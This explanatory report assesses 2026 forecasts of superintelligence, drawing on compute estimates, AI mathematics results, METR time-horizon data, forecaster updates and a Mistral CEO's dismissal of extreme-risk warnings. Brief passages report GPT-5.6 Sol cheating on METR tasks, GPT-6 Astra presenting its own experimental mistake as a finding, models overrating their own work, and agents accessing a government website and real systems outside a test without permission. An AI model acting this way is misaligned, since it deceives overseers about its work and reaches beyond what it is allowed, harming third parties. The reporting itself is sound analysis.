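| 128,000 tokens of input | 1.7 billion | 70 million |

About 3.6 billion people have jobs, so the claim would be true in one corner of the table and false in the others. Including the other 60% of the world's AI computing power could multiply these figures by up to 2.5, but basing them on a stronger model would lower them. Kimi K2.6 was well behind the best models even in the spring of 2026, and Epoch AI's guesses about prices and profit margins imply that GPT-5.5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, cost about four times as much to run. Developers also need many of the chips to train new models.

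All of this assumes that an AI agent does an expert's work as well as the expert. In OpenAI's own November figures, its agents finished fewer than half of its two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. The value of an agent that succeeds half the time depends on how easily someone can tell which half of its work is good. If checking a result takes a person nearly as long as producing it, a billion agents may add little, but in computer-checked mathematics the same success rate would be excellent.

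Adding up workers also ignores the difference between many competent minds and one outstanding one. In 1999, more than 50,000 people played a game of chess over the internet against Garry Kasparov, the world champion, choosing their moves by vote, and Kasparov won. Many average agents would help greatly with work that consists of many separate jobs, such as answering letters or testing software, but they might never find an idea that takes unusual insight. Counting workers could also understate AI's capacity, since a single superintelligent system could be worth more than any number of ordinary experts on some problems. Altman made his claim on the condition that early superintelligence arrived on time, and he may have been assuming this.

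Copies of a model also duplicate each other's thinking, since they have the same training and tend to make the same mistakes. If many copies estimate some quantity, and the correlation between any two of their errors is ρ, averaging the answers of *n* copies is only as accurate as averaging *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, averaging a million copies' answers is about as accurate as averaging ten independent ones, and adding another million makes almost no difference. People share mistakes too, and duplication does no harm when each copy has its own job. But duplication matters for research and large decisions, which are the examples Altman chose.

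### What could speed growth up or slow it down

Better software could change the third measure more than anything else. Cheaper hardware accounts for only a small part of Altman's figure of a tenfold fall in cost each year. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, the computing power that a dollar buys doubles about every two and a half years, which means it grows about 1.3-fold a year. The remaining factor of seven or eight has to come from more efficient models, better ways of running them and lower profit margins. If that yearly gain lasted for three years, the same chips could do more than 400 times as much work of a given quality, and even the lowest figure in the table, 70 million workers, would rise to nearly 30 billion.

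That fall in cost is for AI "of a given quality", so in 2028 companies could run the abilities of 2025 very cheaply. The world would have a huge number of AI workers with 2025's abilities and weaknesses, and there might not be enough suitable work for them. A fall in the cost of tasks that AI can already do is also little evidence of when it will do the rest. Still, anyone who is confident that the useful-work claim is false has to assume that efficiency gains will slow sharply or that quality is a severe limit.

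Software does not affect the first measure. If a new method let a model run on a hundredth of the hardware, the chips would still perform the same number of operations per second, and the comparison with brains would not change.

Operation counts also understate how much newer hardware has improved, because running agents depends as much on memory and on connections between chips as on arithmetic. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists an Inference Performance Index that includes all three. By that measure, capacity for agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6 times. Three years of growth at 4.6 times a year would raise the figures for tokens and workers by another factor of about two and a half.

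Adjusting for utilization has the opposite effect. Epoch AI estimated from the SemiAnalysis test runs that chips achieve about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and only about 30% of their peak memory speed. The token and worker estimates already include these losses, but the first measure, which counts chip operations, does not. Counting only 65% of those operations would widen humanity's lead at the end of 2028 from 11 times to about 17 times in the central estimate.

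The supply of chips is harder to predict. The computing power that companies buy each quarter has been growing about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from about six times in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but these are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Other suppliers have sped up. Broadcom, which makes Google's TPUs, doubled its shipments of computing power from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, reaching 2 million H100-equivalents, nearly as much as the entire stock that Epoch AI was tracking in early 2024.

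Almost all advanced AI chips come from one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, and three companies make most of the fast memory that goes into them. At the end of 2025 this memory was perhaps the tightest limit on production, and an executive at Micron, one of the three, called the gap between supply and demand the worst in 25 years in the industry. A memory shortage would reduce token output and useful work more than raw processing capacity, because fetching data from memory is usually what limits a model's speed while it writes. Chip designers also gained a lot of speed fairly easily by using less precise numbers, going from 32 bits to 8 or even 4, but there is little room to go lower.

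Electricity is another constraint. AI data centers had a capacity of roughly 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, about the peak demand of New York State. Epoch AI's method multiplies the power of the chips by 2.5 to allow for cooling and other equipment. Leading chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, so a stock with 17.6 times the computing power would need about 6.4 times as much electricity, or around 190 gigawatts. That would be very hard to build and connect in three years. Carlsmith's central estimate is 10¹⁵ operations per second per brain. To match humanity at that rate by the end of 2028, data centers would need over 2,000 gigawatts, more than half the world's average electricity use, so on this estimate the raw-processing version of the claim is out of reach by that date.

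Money could run short first. To keep the growth rate up, companies would have to spend about seven times as much on chips in 2028 as in 2025, even with cheaper computing. Google expects capital spending of $180 billion to $190 billion in 2026, about six times as much as in 2022. By June, five of the largest cloud companies were on course to invest more in the third quarter than their businesses brought in, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. They can borrow, but lenders will eventually want evidence that the chips pay for themselves.

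### Checking the claim in 2028

Some parts of the claim will be checkable. Epoch AI will probably be able to estimate total AI computing power at the end of 2028 to within a factor of two. Nobody is likely to know the computing power of a brain nearly as well, so the first measure will still have no definite answer.

For tokens, the main obstacle is secrecy. Google occasionally announces its total but combines the tokens its models read with those they write, and Epoch AI had to guess the sizes of the models behind the worldwide figures. If companies published output separately for each model, outsiders could easily settle the second version. That version is also the least interesting, because a data center can write more than humanity speaks without understanding anything better than a person does.

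The third is the one worth checking, and parts of the method already exist. The testing company Artificial Analysis has a benchmark called AA-AgentPerf that replays recorded coding sessions to measure how many agents a system can run at once, at an acceptable speed, per megawatt of power. Multiplying the result by the total power of the world's AI data centers would give a rough count of possible agents. Researchers would then have to give those agents and human experts the same representative sample of work, including long projects, and count the time people spend on supervision and repairs. Nobody has done this for intellectual work as a whole, and even agreeing on the sample would be difficult.

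Economic statistics could check Altman's claim only indirectly, because he spoke of capacity rather than use. Data centers could be capable of most of the world's intellectual work while companies and governments used them for only a small part of it. People do not use their full capacity either, since someone who stacks shelves all day is also capable of other mental work. A fair comparison would have to treat unused capacity the same way for data centers and people.

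If the claim did come true in the sense of useful work, most of the world's intellectual capacity would belong to a few companies in one or two countries. Human intelligence is spread roughly evenly over the world's population, but by Epoch AI's count, about 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 8% of the tracked total. Altman warned about this concentration of power in the same speech.

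OpenAI could make the forecast testable by naming the kinds of work it has in mind, the standard the work must reach, and how much human help is allowed. Otherwise, at the end of 2028, Altman could reasonably say he was right based on the number of tokens, and a critic who counted operations could reasonably disagree.

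## Does the evidence up to December 2026 support the forecasts?

Ten months after the New Delhi summit, it is too early to tell whether any of the forecasts are right, because even the earliest date, Altman's for early versions of superintelligence, is more than a year away. But each forecast implies something about what should have happened by now. If Altman is right, AI should already be producing research that the best scientists respect, in mathematics and other fields, with less and less help from people. It should also be getting better at the open-ended decisions that executives make.

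Hassabis's forecast would look too optimistic if AI systems had barely improved at continual learning, long-term planning and consistency while their scores on other tests rose sharply, and too cautious if those weaknesses were disappearing within months. Amodei's "small number of years" is so vague that almost nothing in 2026 could count against it except a complete halt in progress.

### Three results in mathematics

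FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of original mathematics problems, arranged in tiers of increasing difficulty. When it launched in late 2024, the best models solved about 2% of the problems, and *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) describes a feeling at the time that scores would stay below 5% for years. Within months, scores reached 10 to 25%, so Epoch AI added a harder Tier 4 of research-level problems. The best score on that tier was about 5% in July 2025. In September 2026, the AI newsletter Latent Space reported that OpenAI's newly launched GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%.

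The model had no human help with these problems, but the people who wrote them already knew the answers. Each problem has a single exact answer so that a program can mark it, which means a model can get credit for an answer without proving it. The result shows that AI can solve extremely hard problems once somebody has stated them precisely. Research also involves finding such problems, and often nobody knows whether a solution exists.

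The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. Mathematicians had not known whether a smooth flow could develop infinite speeds under these equations. On 8 September, OpenAI published a proof that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to Live Science, about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours.

How much the agents owed to people is disputed. Hours before OpenAI's announcement, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster posted about progress that he and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had made on the same problem. Their work built on a program that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started, according to the Computational Complexity blog post *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of this unpublished work, and OpenAI denies having seen it. If Buckmaster is right, the agents started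 out knowing which approach was likely to succeed, which is one of the most valuable hints in mathematics, though they still had to turn it into a 166-page proof.

OpenAI also wrote the whole proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) uses an old rule of thumb that translating a textbook page into such a language takes a person 40 hours, and guesses that a page of a research paper takes 20 times as long. At that rate, 166 pages would take 132,800 hours, while OpenAI needed 17. The comparison somewhat overstates the AI's advantage, because the human figure counts hours of labor and OpenAI's counts elapsed time, during which many agents may have been working at once. But even a much smaller time saving would change mathematics, because authors could have almost any long proof checked.

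The most famous result came on 20 November, when Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. This conjecture from 1859 limits how far the number of primes below a given number can differ from a standard estimate. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, which several independent checking programs have verified (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Alpöge also tried to write a version for human readers, which ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*).

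The human role is clearer here. Alpöge says he began with an easier version of the problem and then steered the work toward an area where he hoped to combine two ideas, while Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end (MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026)). Alpöge therefore made much of the choice of where to look, which is a large part of what Hassabis calls scientific taste. This makes the proof better evidence for what an expert can do with AI than for what AI can do alone. Mathematicians are still checking a 900-page draft proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo. If it is correct, he will have solved the same problem on his own, without AI.

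Even with these qualifications, the year's mathematics went far beyond what informed people expected. The leading mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Williams also reports that a panel of forecasters with good track records gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven Millennium Prize problems by the end of the year. OpenAI also released 706 significant results at once in October. In February, Altman's best mathematical evidence was roughly five correct answers to questions that their authors had already solved. His forecast about superhuman research is much easier to believe now, at least for mathematics.

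### Work without an answer key

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that AGI was here, according to Latent Space. The next month Epoch AI published *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), which reports a trial of the same model on its own employees' work. The group chose tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools as an employee would. Epoch AI graded the results against the requirements it would apply to a person's work, so a score of 100% would mean that it could safely hand over the task.

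GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 did best, averaging 65% each. The models tended to meet the easier requirements, and Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every piece of work, so the scores do not mean AI could do 65% of the job. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models. It allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. A careful researcher would have noticed the mistake and rerun the experiment, but GPT-6 Astra reported the failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style.

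Epoch AI repeated the trial in November with six models, including newer ones. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they score about the same on Epoch AI's index of ordinary benchmarks. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the main findings. They also rated their own work above better work by people, which is a concern for anyone hoping to use AI to check AI's work.

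This is a small trial at one research organization, and the tasks may be unusually hard for machines or unusually suited to Epoch AI's staff. But it tests whether a model can recognize good work when no program can check it, which mathematics does not. The results also changed quickly. In February, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho had tried to automate his own tasks, and AI failed all of them. By October, Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart in one try, so Hong and colleagues dropped that task from the trial and Epoch AI partly automated it. In November, two Claude models reached the level of an outside contractor at analyzing a data center.

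METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found a similar weakness. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The evidence for a superhuman scientist is also much weaker outside mathematics. In *FrontierMat* (2026), a test of materials research, no general-purpose model solved any of the 129 problems, although GPT-6 Astra was probably the best of the five models analyzed.

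### Have the missing abilities improved?

Of the three gaps that Hassabis named in New Delhi, continual learning has the least convincing solution. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude can save notes about a user and read the relevant ones in later conversations, and coding agents keep similar notes in files. These notes are useful, but an assistant that relies on them is like an employee who forgets everything overnight and reads a diary each morning. The employee can write down that a client dislikes long reports, but a skill that takes months of practice is much harder to write down.

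Researchers have also tried to let models change their own parameters. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT trained a model to write its own study notes on a passage and then train on them. When it later answered questions without seeing the passage, it got 47% right, compared with about 33% when it had trained on the passage alone. But as it trained on more passages, it did worse on the earlier ones, a decades-old problem known as catastrophic forgetting. In November 2025, Google researchers proposed a method called Nested Learning, in which some parts of a model change quickly to take in new information while others change slowly to preserve old skills. Both projects used small models, and neither showed that a leading model could learn a job over months.

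Models have become very good at learning within a single task. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of unfamiliar games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the aim. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on it, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. That is hard to reconcile with the view that AI can only repeat its training. But the test measures quick learning rather than lasting learning, because a player can forget a game's rules afterwards without losing any points. Fable 5.1's cluttered chart suggests that even quick learning works less well for matters of taste.

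AI models have become consistent enough that researchers now have to look for failures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues at Google, November 2026) collects 544 questions that people find easy, starting from ones that some model had already answered wrongly. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. The average fell to 86% when a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and slightly changed versions of a question.

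Arithmetic explains some of that fall. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent mistakes, would answer all five versions correctly about 86% of the time, because 0.97⁵ is 0.86. People also make mistakes on repeated questions. Models fail less often in general than on this exam, since the researchers built it from known failures. But this kind of reliability matters to a company that uses a model for thousands of simple decisions a day. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with those than with text, so the remaining inconsistency may have more to do with perception than with reasoning.

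A more practical test gives similar results. *EarthRecord* (2026) has AI agents use four decades of satellite images to answer 226 questions about how land has changed, and compares three attempts at each question.

| Model | Right all three times | Right once or twice | Never right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 193 | 13 | 20 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 174 | 18 | 34 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 164 | 36 | 26 |
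| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 93 | 83 | 50 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 42 | 100 | 84 |

When asked an identical question three times, the strongest models rarely switch between right and wrong answers. If they fail, they usually fail every time, which makes the problem easier to find but means that asking again won't help. The small GPT-6 Luna gave mixed results on 44% of the questions, so Hassabis's complaint that models are good and bad at "the same things" fits cheap models much better than the best ones. The best models' consistency is considerable progress on a weakness he thought was probably among the biggest, though repeating a question is an easier test than rewording it.

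### How long a task can AI finish?

The best-known measure related to long-term planning is METR's *time horizon*. It is the length of task, measured by how long a person needs, that a model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the method. METR first times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software. Then it gives models the same tasks and fits a curve that shows how their success rate falls as tasks get longer. If a task takes a person *t* hours and the model's horizon is *h* hours, the chance of success is roughly

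1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where β sets how steeply the curve falls. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

The horizon therefore does not measure how long a model can work by itself, and a model with a one-week horizon does not reliably finish a week's work. In METR's original results, models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks about a fifth as long as their 50% horizon. If that still holds, a model with a 40-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on 8-hour tasks and about 20% of the time on 200-hour tasks.

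METR's figures rose quickly in 2026. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, guessed that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. The leading model then had a horizon of about five hours. A few weeks later METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at around twelve hours, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) concluded that the forecast had been much too conservative. By November the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*).

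If that pace continued, the horizon would reach roughly 700 hours, or more than four months of full-time work, by February 2028, around Altman's date for early superintelligence. By the end of 2028 it would be over two years of work. Hassabis said current systems could not plan over years as people do. On this trend, AI systems would begin to do so, at least in software, well before 2031, the start of his range for AGI.

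But the exact numbers are uncertain. Before METR updated its tasks in November, only 5 of the 228 took people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, so a few lucky successes could greatly change a model's estimated horizon. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In June, METR also caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on tasks. It estimated the model's horizon at 11 hours if it counted those runs as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust.

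The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR had better people attempt the harder tasks, because those tasks would then look shorter than they are.

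The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. It also reported the models' failure to design any useful evaluations. METR (2026) had seen a similar weakness in June, when it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before release. The model solved some software tasks that no public model had solved before, but on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Models thus seem to have improved enormously at planning towards a fixed goal, but less at planning when they have to choose the goal themselves.

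### What independent forecasters expect

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, now expects faster progress than Altman did in New Delhi. Its November report, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), forecasts two milestones. The first, a "Superhuman AI Researcher", is reached when a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI ones, even if it could then employ the best human team in the world. All the forecasters think this will probably happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI down much. The second, "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks. This is a higher bar than Altman's superintelligence, but the forecasters give it a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, which is earlier than his date.

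Their main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. A combined score for the company's models had been rising by about 15 points a year, but since October 2025 it had risen by about 29, which METR estimated was 1.9 times the earlier pace (凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026)). METR guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the extra speed. The extra speed is 0.9 times the old pace, and 80% of that is about 0.7, so AI alone would raise progress to about 1.7 times the old pace. In August, even the AI Futures Project's most aggressive model had put the chance of reaching that speedup by November at less than 4%.

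An acceleration that large could lead to the recursive self-improvement that worries Altman. But the estimate is uncertain at every step. The 95% interval for the 1.9 figure runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The 80% figure is explicitly a guess. METR says growth in computing power does not explain the speed-up, but the public version of its report leaves out the supporting evidence. Most of the tests behind the score have clear goals and checkable results, so the score could rise much faster than the ability to do research.

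Lifland and colleagues used several methods to turn this into dates. Most of the methods point to 2027, and the latest date is mid-2028. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of them rely on the same METR report or on Anthropic's own figures. One method takes the group's existing model and keeps only the scenarios that match the new estimate. That model gave less than a 4% chance to something that now seems to have happened, so the model itself may be wrong, and the forecasters admit they have not worked out why.

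Their earlier record suggests that their forecasts could be too early or too late. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as their scenario predicted, a figure they later raised to 75%. In April they moved their forecast date for automating programming to more than a year earlier (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). They changed little in August. Unlike Altman and Hassabis, they don't sell AI models, but they campaign for a slowdown, and alarming forecasts help that cause.

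Others have also shortened their timelines. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028 (Nextgov/FCW, 2026, *'I was seriously wrong'*). The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who argued in 2025 that the lack of continual learning would hold AI back, now expects superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher, thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Quickly, There's No Time*). Many of these changes were responses to METR's report, so they are not independent evidence.

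AI researchers as a whole were far more cautious when Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and a 50% chance that machines could take over every occupation by 2116. The two questions are close in meaning, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled forecast. They also answered before nearly all the results described here. The survey is mostly useful for showing that experts can expect much slower progress, and that the wording of a question can affect their answers more than the evidence does.

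| Forecaster | When | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027, without a major slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually everything | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Sentinel | November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | November 2026 | Superintelligence | By 2030 |
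| Grace and colleagues' survey | Late 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 50% by 2047 |

### The case for longer timelines

The best current argument against the short forecasts uses the AI companies' own data. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the length of tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI and Google with estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The task lengths in the *AI 2027* scenario are more than 100 times too high for both companies. Naam argues that real research is much messier than a benchmark because its goals are unclear and its results can't be checked automatically.

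A 33-fold gap need not mean a long delay. It is about five doublings, which would take a year and a half at 3.6 months each. That would move Altman's date for early superintelligence from early 2028 to the second half of 2029. This assumes that real-world performance improves as fast as the benchmark, but Naam reports that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October. If so, the delay gets longer every month. However, four months is a short period, and employees may give AI harder tasks as it improves, which would hide some of the progress. Naam's data are still closer than METR's software tasks to what Altman and Hassabis were predicting.

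Yann LeCun has a more fundamental objection. He thinks that language models lack lasting memory, the ability to plan and a proper understanding of the physical world, and that more text and computing power won't supply these. In a 2024 conversation with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he argued that most of what we know about the world never appears in text, and compared the data that models and children learn from. A large model had trained on about 10¹³ tokens, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and if the optic nerves carry 20 megabytes a second, the child has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes, or 50 times as much.

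*Humanity's First Exam* fits part of this argument, since nearly three quarters of the mistakes were visual. But the byte count is weak evidence, because neighboring moments of vision are almost identical and most of those 10¹⁵ bytes are therefore repetition. People born blind also grow up to be as intelligent as anyone else, and developers now train models on images and video as well as text. LeCun has also argued that small errors accumulate as a model writes, so long chains of reasoning must eventually go wrong. A 166-page proof and week-long software tasks are strong evidence against that claim, because agents can evidently find and repair many of their mistakes. The evidence supports his point about memory better, as the work on continual learning shows.

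Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who often criticizes exaggerated claims about AI, was not surprised that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks, and said researchers needed to do much more to understand them. That seems right. Hassabis's original range of five to eight years could still prove too short if judgment is a separate ability that improves slowly, but even his October forecast may be reasonable if judgment lags behind mathematics by only a year or two.

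### Why mathematics may be a poor guide to other work

The difference arises in training, because reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the results, which it can do in mathematics and programming but not in management.

Reliable checking also makes an AI system with a low success rate more useful. Suppose a system has a one-in-a-thousand chance of proving a theorem on any attempt. If it makes 10,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%, and Lean can identify a correct proof. If the system had the same chance of writing a brilliant business strategy, 10,000 attempts would probably produce about ten, but someone would have to find them among 9,990 worse ones, and the company could not try them all. A system that rarely succeeds can therefore still produce historic results in mathematics, but most jobs depend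 on ordinary performance every day.

A mathematical problem is also fully stated on the page, whereas an employee has to know which colleague to ask, which rules people ignore, and why last year's plan failed. Because the parts of a job depend on each other, speeding up some of them may not help much. If AI instantly did the 80% of a job that is easiest to check and a person still had to do the rest, the work would go five times as fast, but the employer would still need that person.

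So Altman could be right about a superhuman mathematician in 2028 even if AI still cannot run a medium-sized company by then. Williams describes a similar possibility, in which models solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding.

Progress on tasks with a clear measure of success could still lead to progress on the missing abilities, because much of AI research consists of programming and experiments with measurable results. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study in which people tried to make a training program run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The task was narrow and had a clear measure of success, so the result fits the pattern of the year. But if continual learning turns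 out to need a better training method, people might find one much sooner with tools like these, and progress in mathematics would then have been a better guide than the sceptics think.

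## Why did Arthur Mensch call warnings of extreme risk a distraction?

On 20 February, the day after his speech at the summit, Mensch discussed American AI companies' warnings in a New Delhi interview with the newspaper Le Monde and the radio station France Inter. Altman had just suggested an IAEA for AI, and in January Amodei had published a long essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, about the dangers of advanced systems and of people using them to make biological weapons. "These are mostly distraction tactics," Mensch replied, according to Le Monde's *CEO of Mistral AI says warnings about extreme risks of artificial intelligence* (2026).

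Mensch thought the real danger in the near future was "massive influence on how people think and how they vote". He added that the tools for this were "in the hands of the very people who are talking about extreme risks". He called scenarios in which AI wipes out humanity "still science fiction" and said speeches about them were "mostly" diversions, "very deliberately crafted". Le Monde's headline uses the weaker "often", though either word allows that some of the warnings are sincere.

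Influence worried Mensch so much because a few companies could come to control it. In his speech on 19 February, he told delegates that he did not want "three or four enormous companies" to own the making of AI and access to information, according to European Business Magazine's *What Happened at the AI Summit in Delhi?* If most people get their news and advice from a few assistants, their owners can tilt the answers, and users have little chance of noticing. Mensch had already warned of an "information oligopoly" and called assistants such as ChatGPT and Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, potential "thought control instruments".

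### What he said before and after

Mensch has played down extreme risks for as long as he has run Mistral. When the company released its first model in 2023, people found it would explain how to make a bomb, which the leading chatbots refused to do. "It was not a mistake," he told Sifted, a European technology news site. He compared a model to a programming language, which people can use to write useful software or malware.

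In April 2024 Mensch told the New York Times that the big technology companies had a "very religious" fascination with AGI (reported in Fortune, 2024). He described talk of AGI as talk of creating God, and said that as an atheist he did not believe in it. The joke is a poor argument, because people can talk about a technology in religious terms and still build it.

Mensch's idea of the main danger has changed. In 2025 it was people becoming lazy and losing their skills, according to The Bridge Chronicle's *Mistral AI CEO Sounds Alarm*. In New Delhi it was political influence. In June 2026 he accused his American competitors of a "marketing of fear", as franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026) reports. OpenAI and Anthropic were asking for regulation, and he thought they only wanted to stop others from catching up.

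In September he made a different accusation, telling the broadcaster CNBC that the American safety debate had been "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors". By then, according to *'A cover for the negligence'* (Constantin, 2026), an OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government website without permission, and Anthropic had described three cases in which its Claude models reached the internet during a test and got into an organization's real systems. Mensch said that agents with many tools "can go and do things that you do not expect", and that companies needed systems to contain them.

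By September, Mensch accepted that AI agents could escape their operators' control in small ways, since he blamed his competitors' negligence for letting it happen. This is a much weaker claim than that AI could end humanity, but it still takes the danger more seriously than the phrase "science fiction" does.

### The argument in three claims

Mensch's remarks in New Delhi combine three claims:

1. Extreme risks from AI are not real yet.
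2. Warnings about them draw attention away from harms that are real, especially influence over opinions and votes.
3. The people who give the warnings profit from this, because they own the tools that do the harm.

None of these claims follows from the others. Whether a warning is true does not determine whether it distracts people from something more urgent. Even if all three claims are true, nobody may have planned the diversion. To show that the speeches were "deliberately crafted" for this purpose, Mensch would need evidence of intent, such as internal documents, and the published interview contains none.

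### Are extreme risks still science fiction?

The word "still" limits Mensch's claim to the present, while Altman and Amodei were mostly warning about systems they expected within a few years, so all three could be right. Governments have to judge whether they can safely wait until the danger is obvious, given how long defenses such as an AI version of the IAEA would take to build.

"Extreme risk" also covers both dangers Hassabis named to the BBC, misuse and loss of control. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that warnings about loss of control usually assume AGI or superintelligence, so someone who does not believe in AGI has a reason to dismiss them. But a terrorist who wants to design a pathogen needs only a model that knows enough biology and will help him, and that model does not have to be AGI.

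The same month as the summit, an international group of researchers led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published a survey of the risks for governments, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Its contributors include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who warn that AI could cause human extinction, as well as skeptics such as Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan. People on both sides evidently consider the subject worth serious study, although that does not prove that the danger is real.

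The best experiment on biological misuse partly supports Mensch. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. A randomly chosen half could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety filters. The others had only the internet. Both groups worked without human guidance and used a harmless virus for tasks that together model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence.

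Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, probably because so much laboratory work is manual and easier to learn by watching. In this trial, AI models were less useful to beginners in the laboratory than many people had inferred from the models' very good results on written biology tests.

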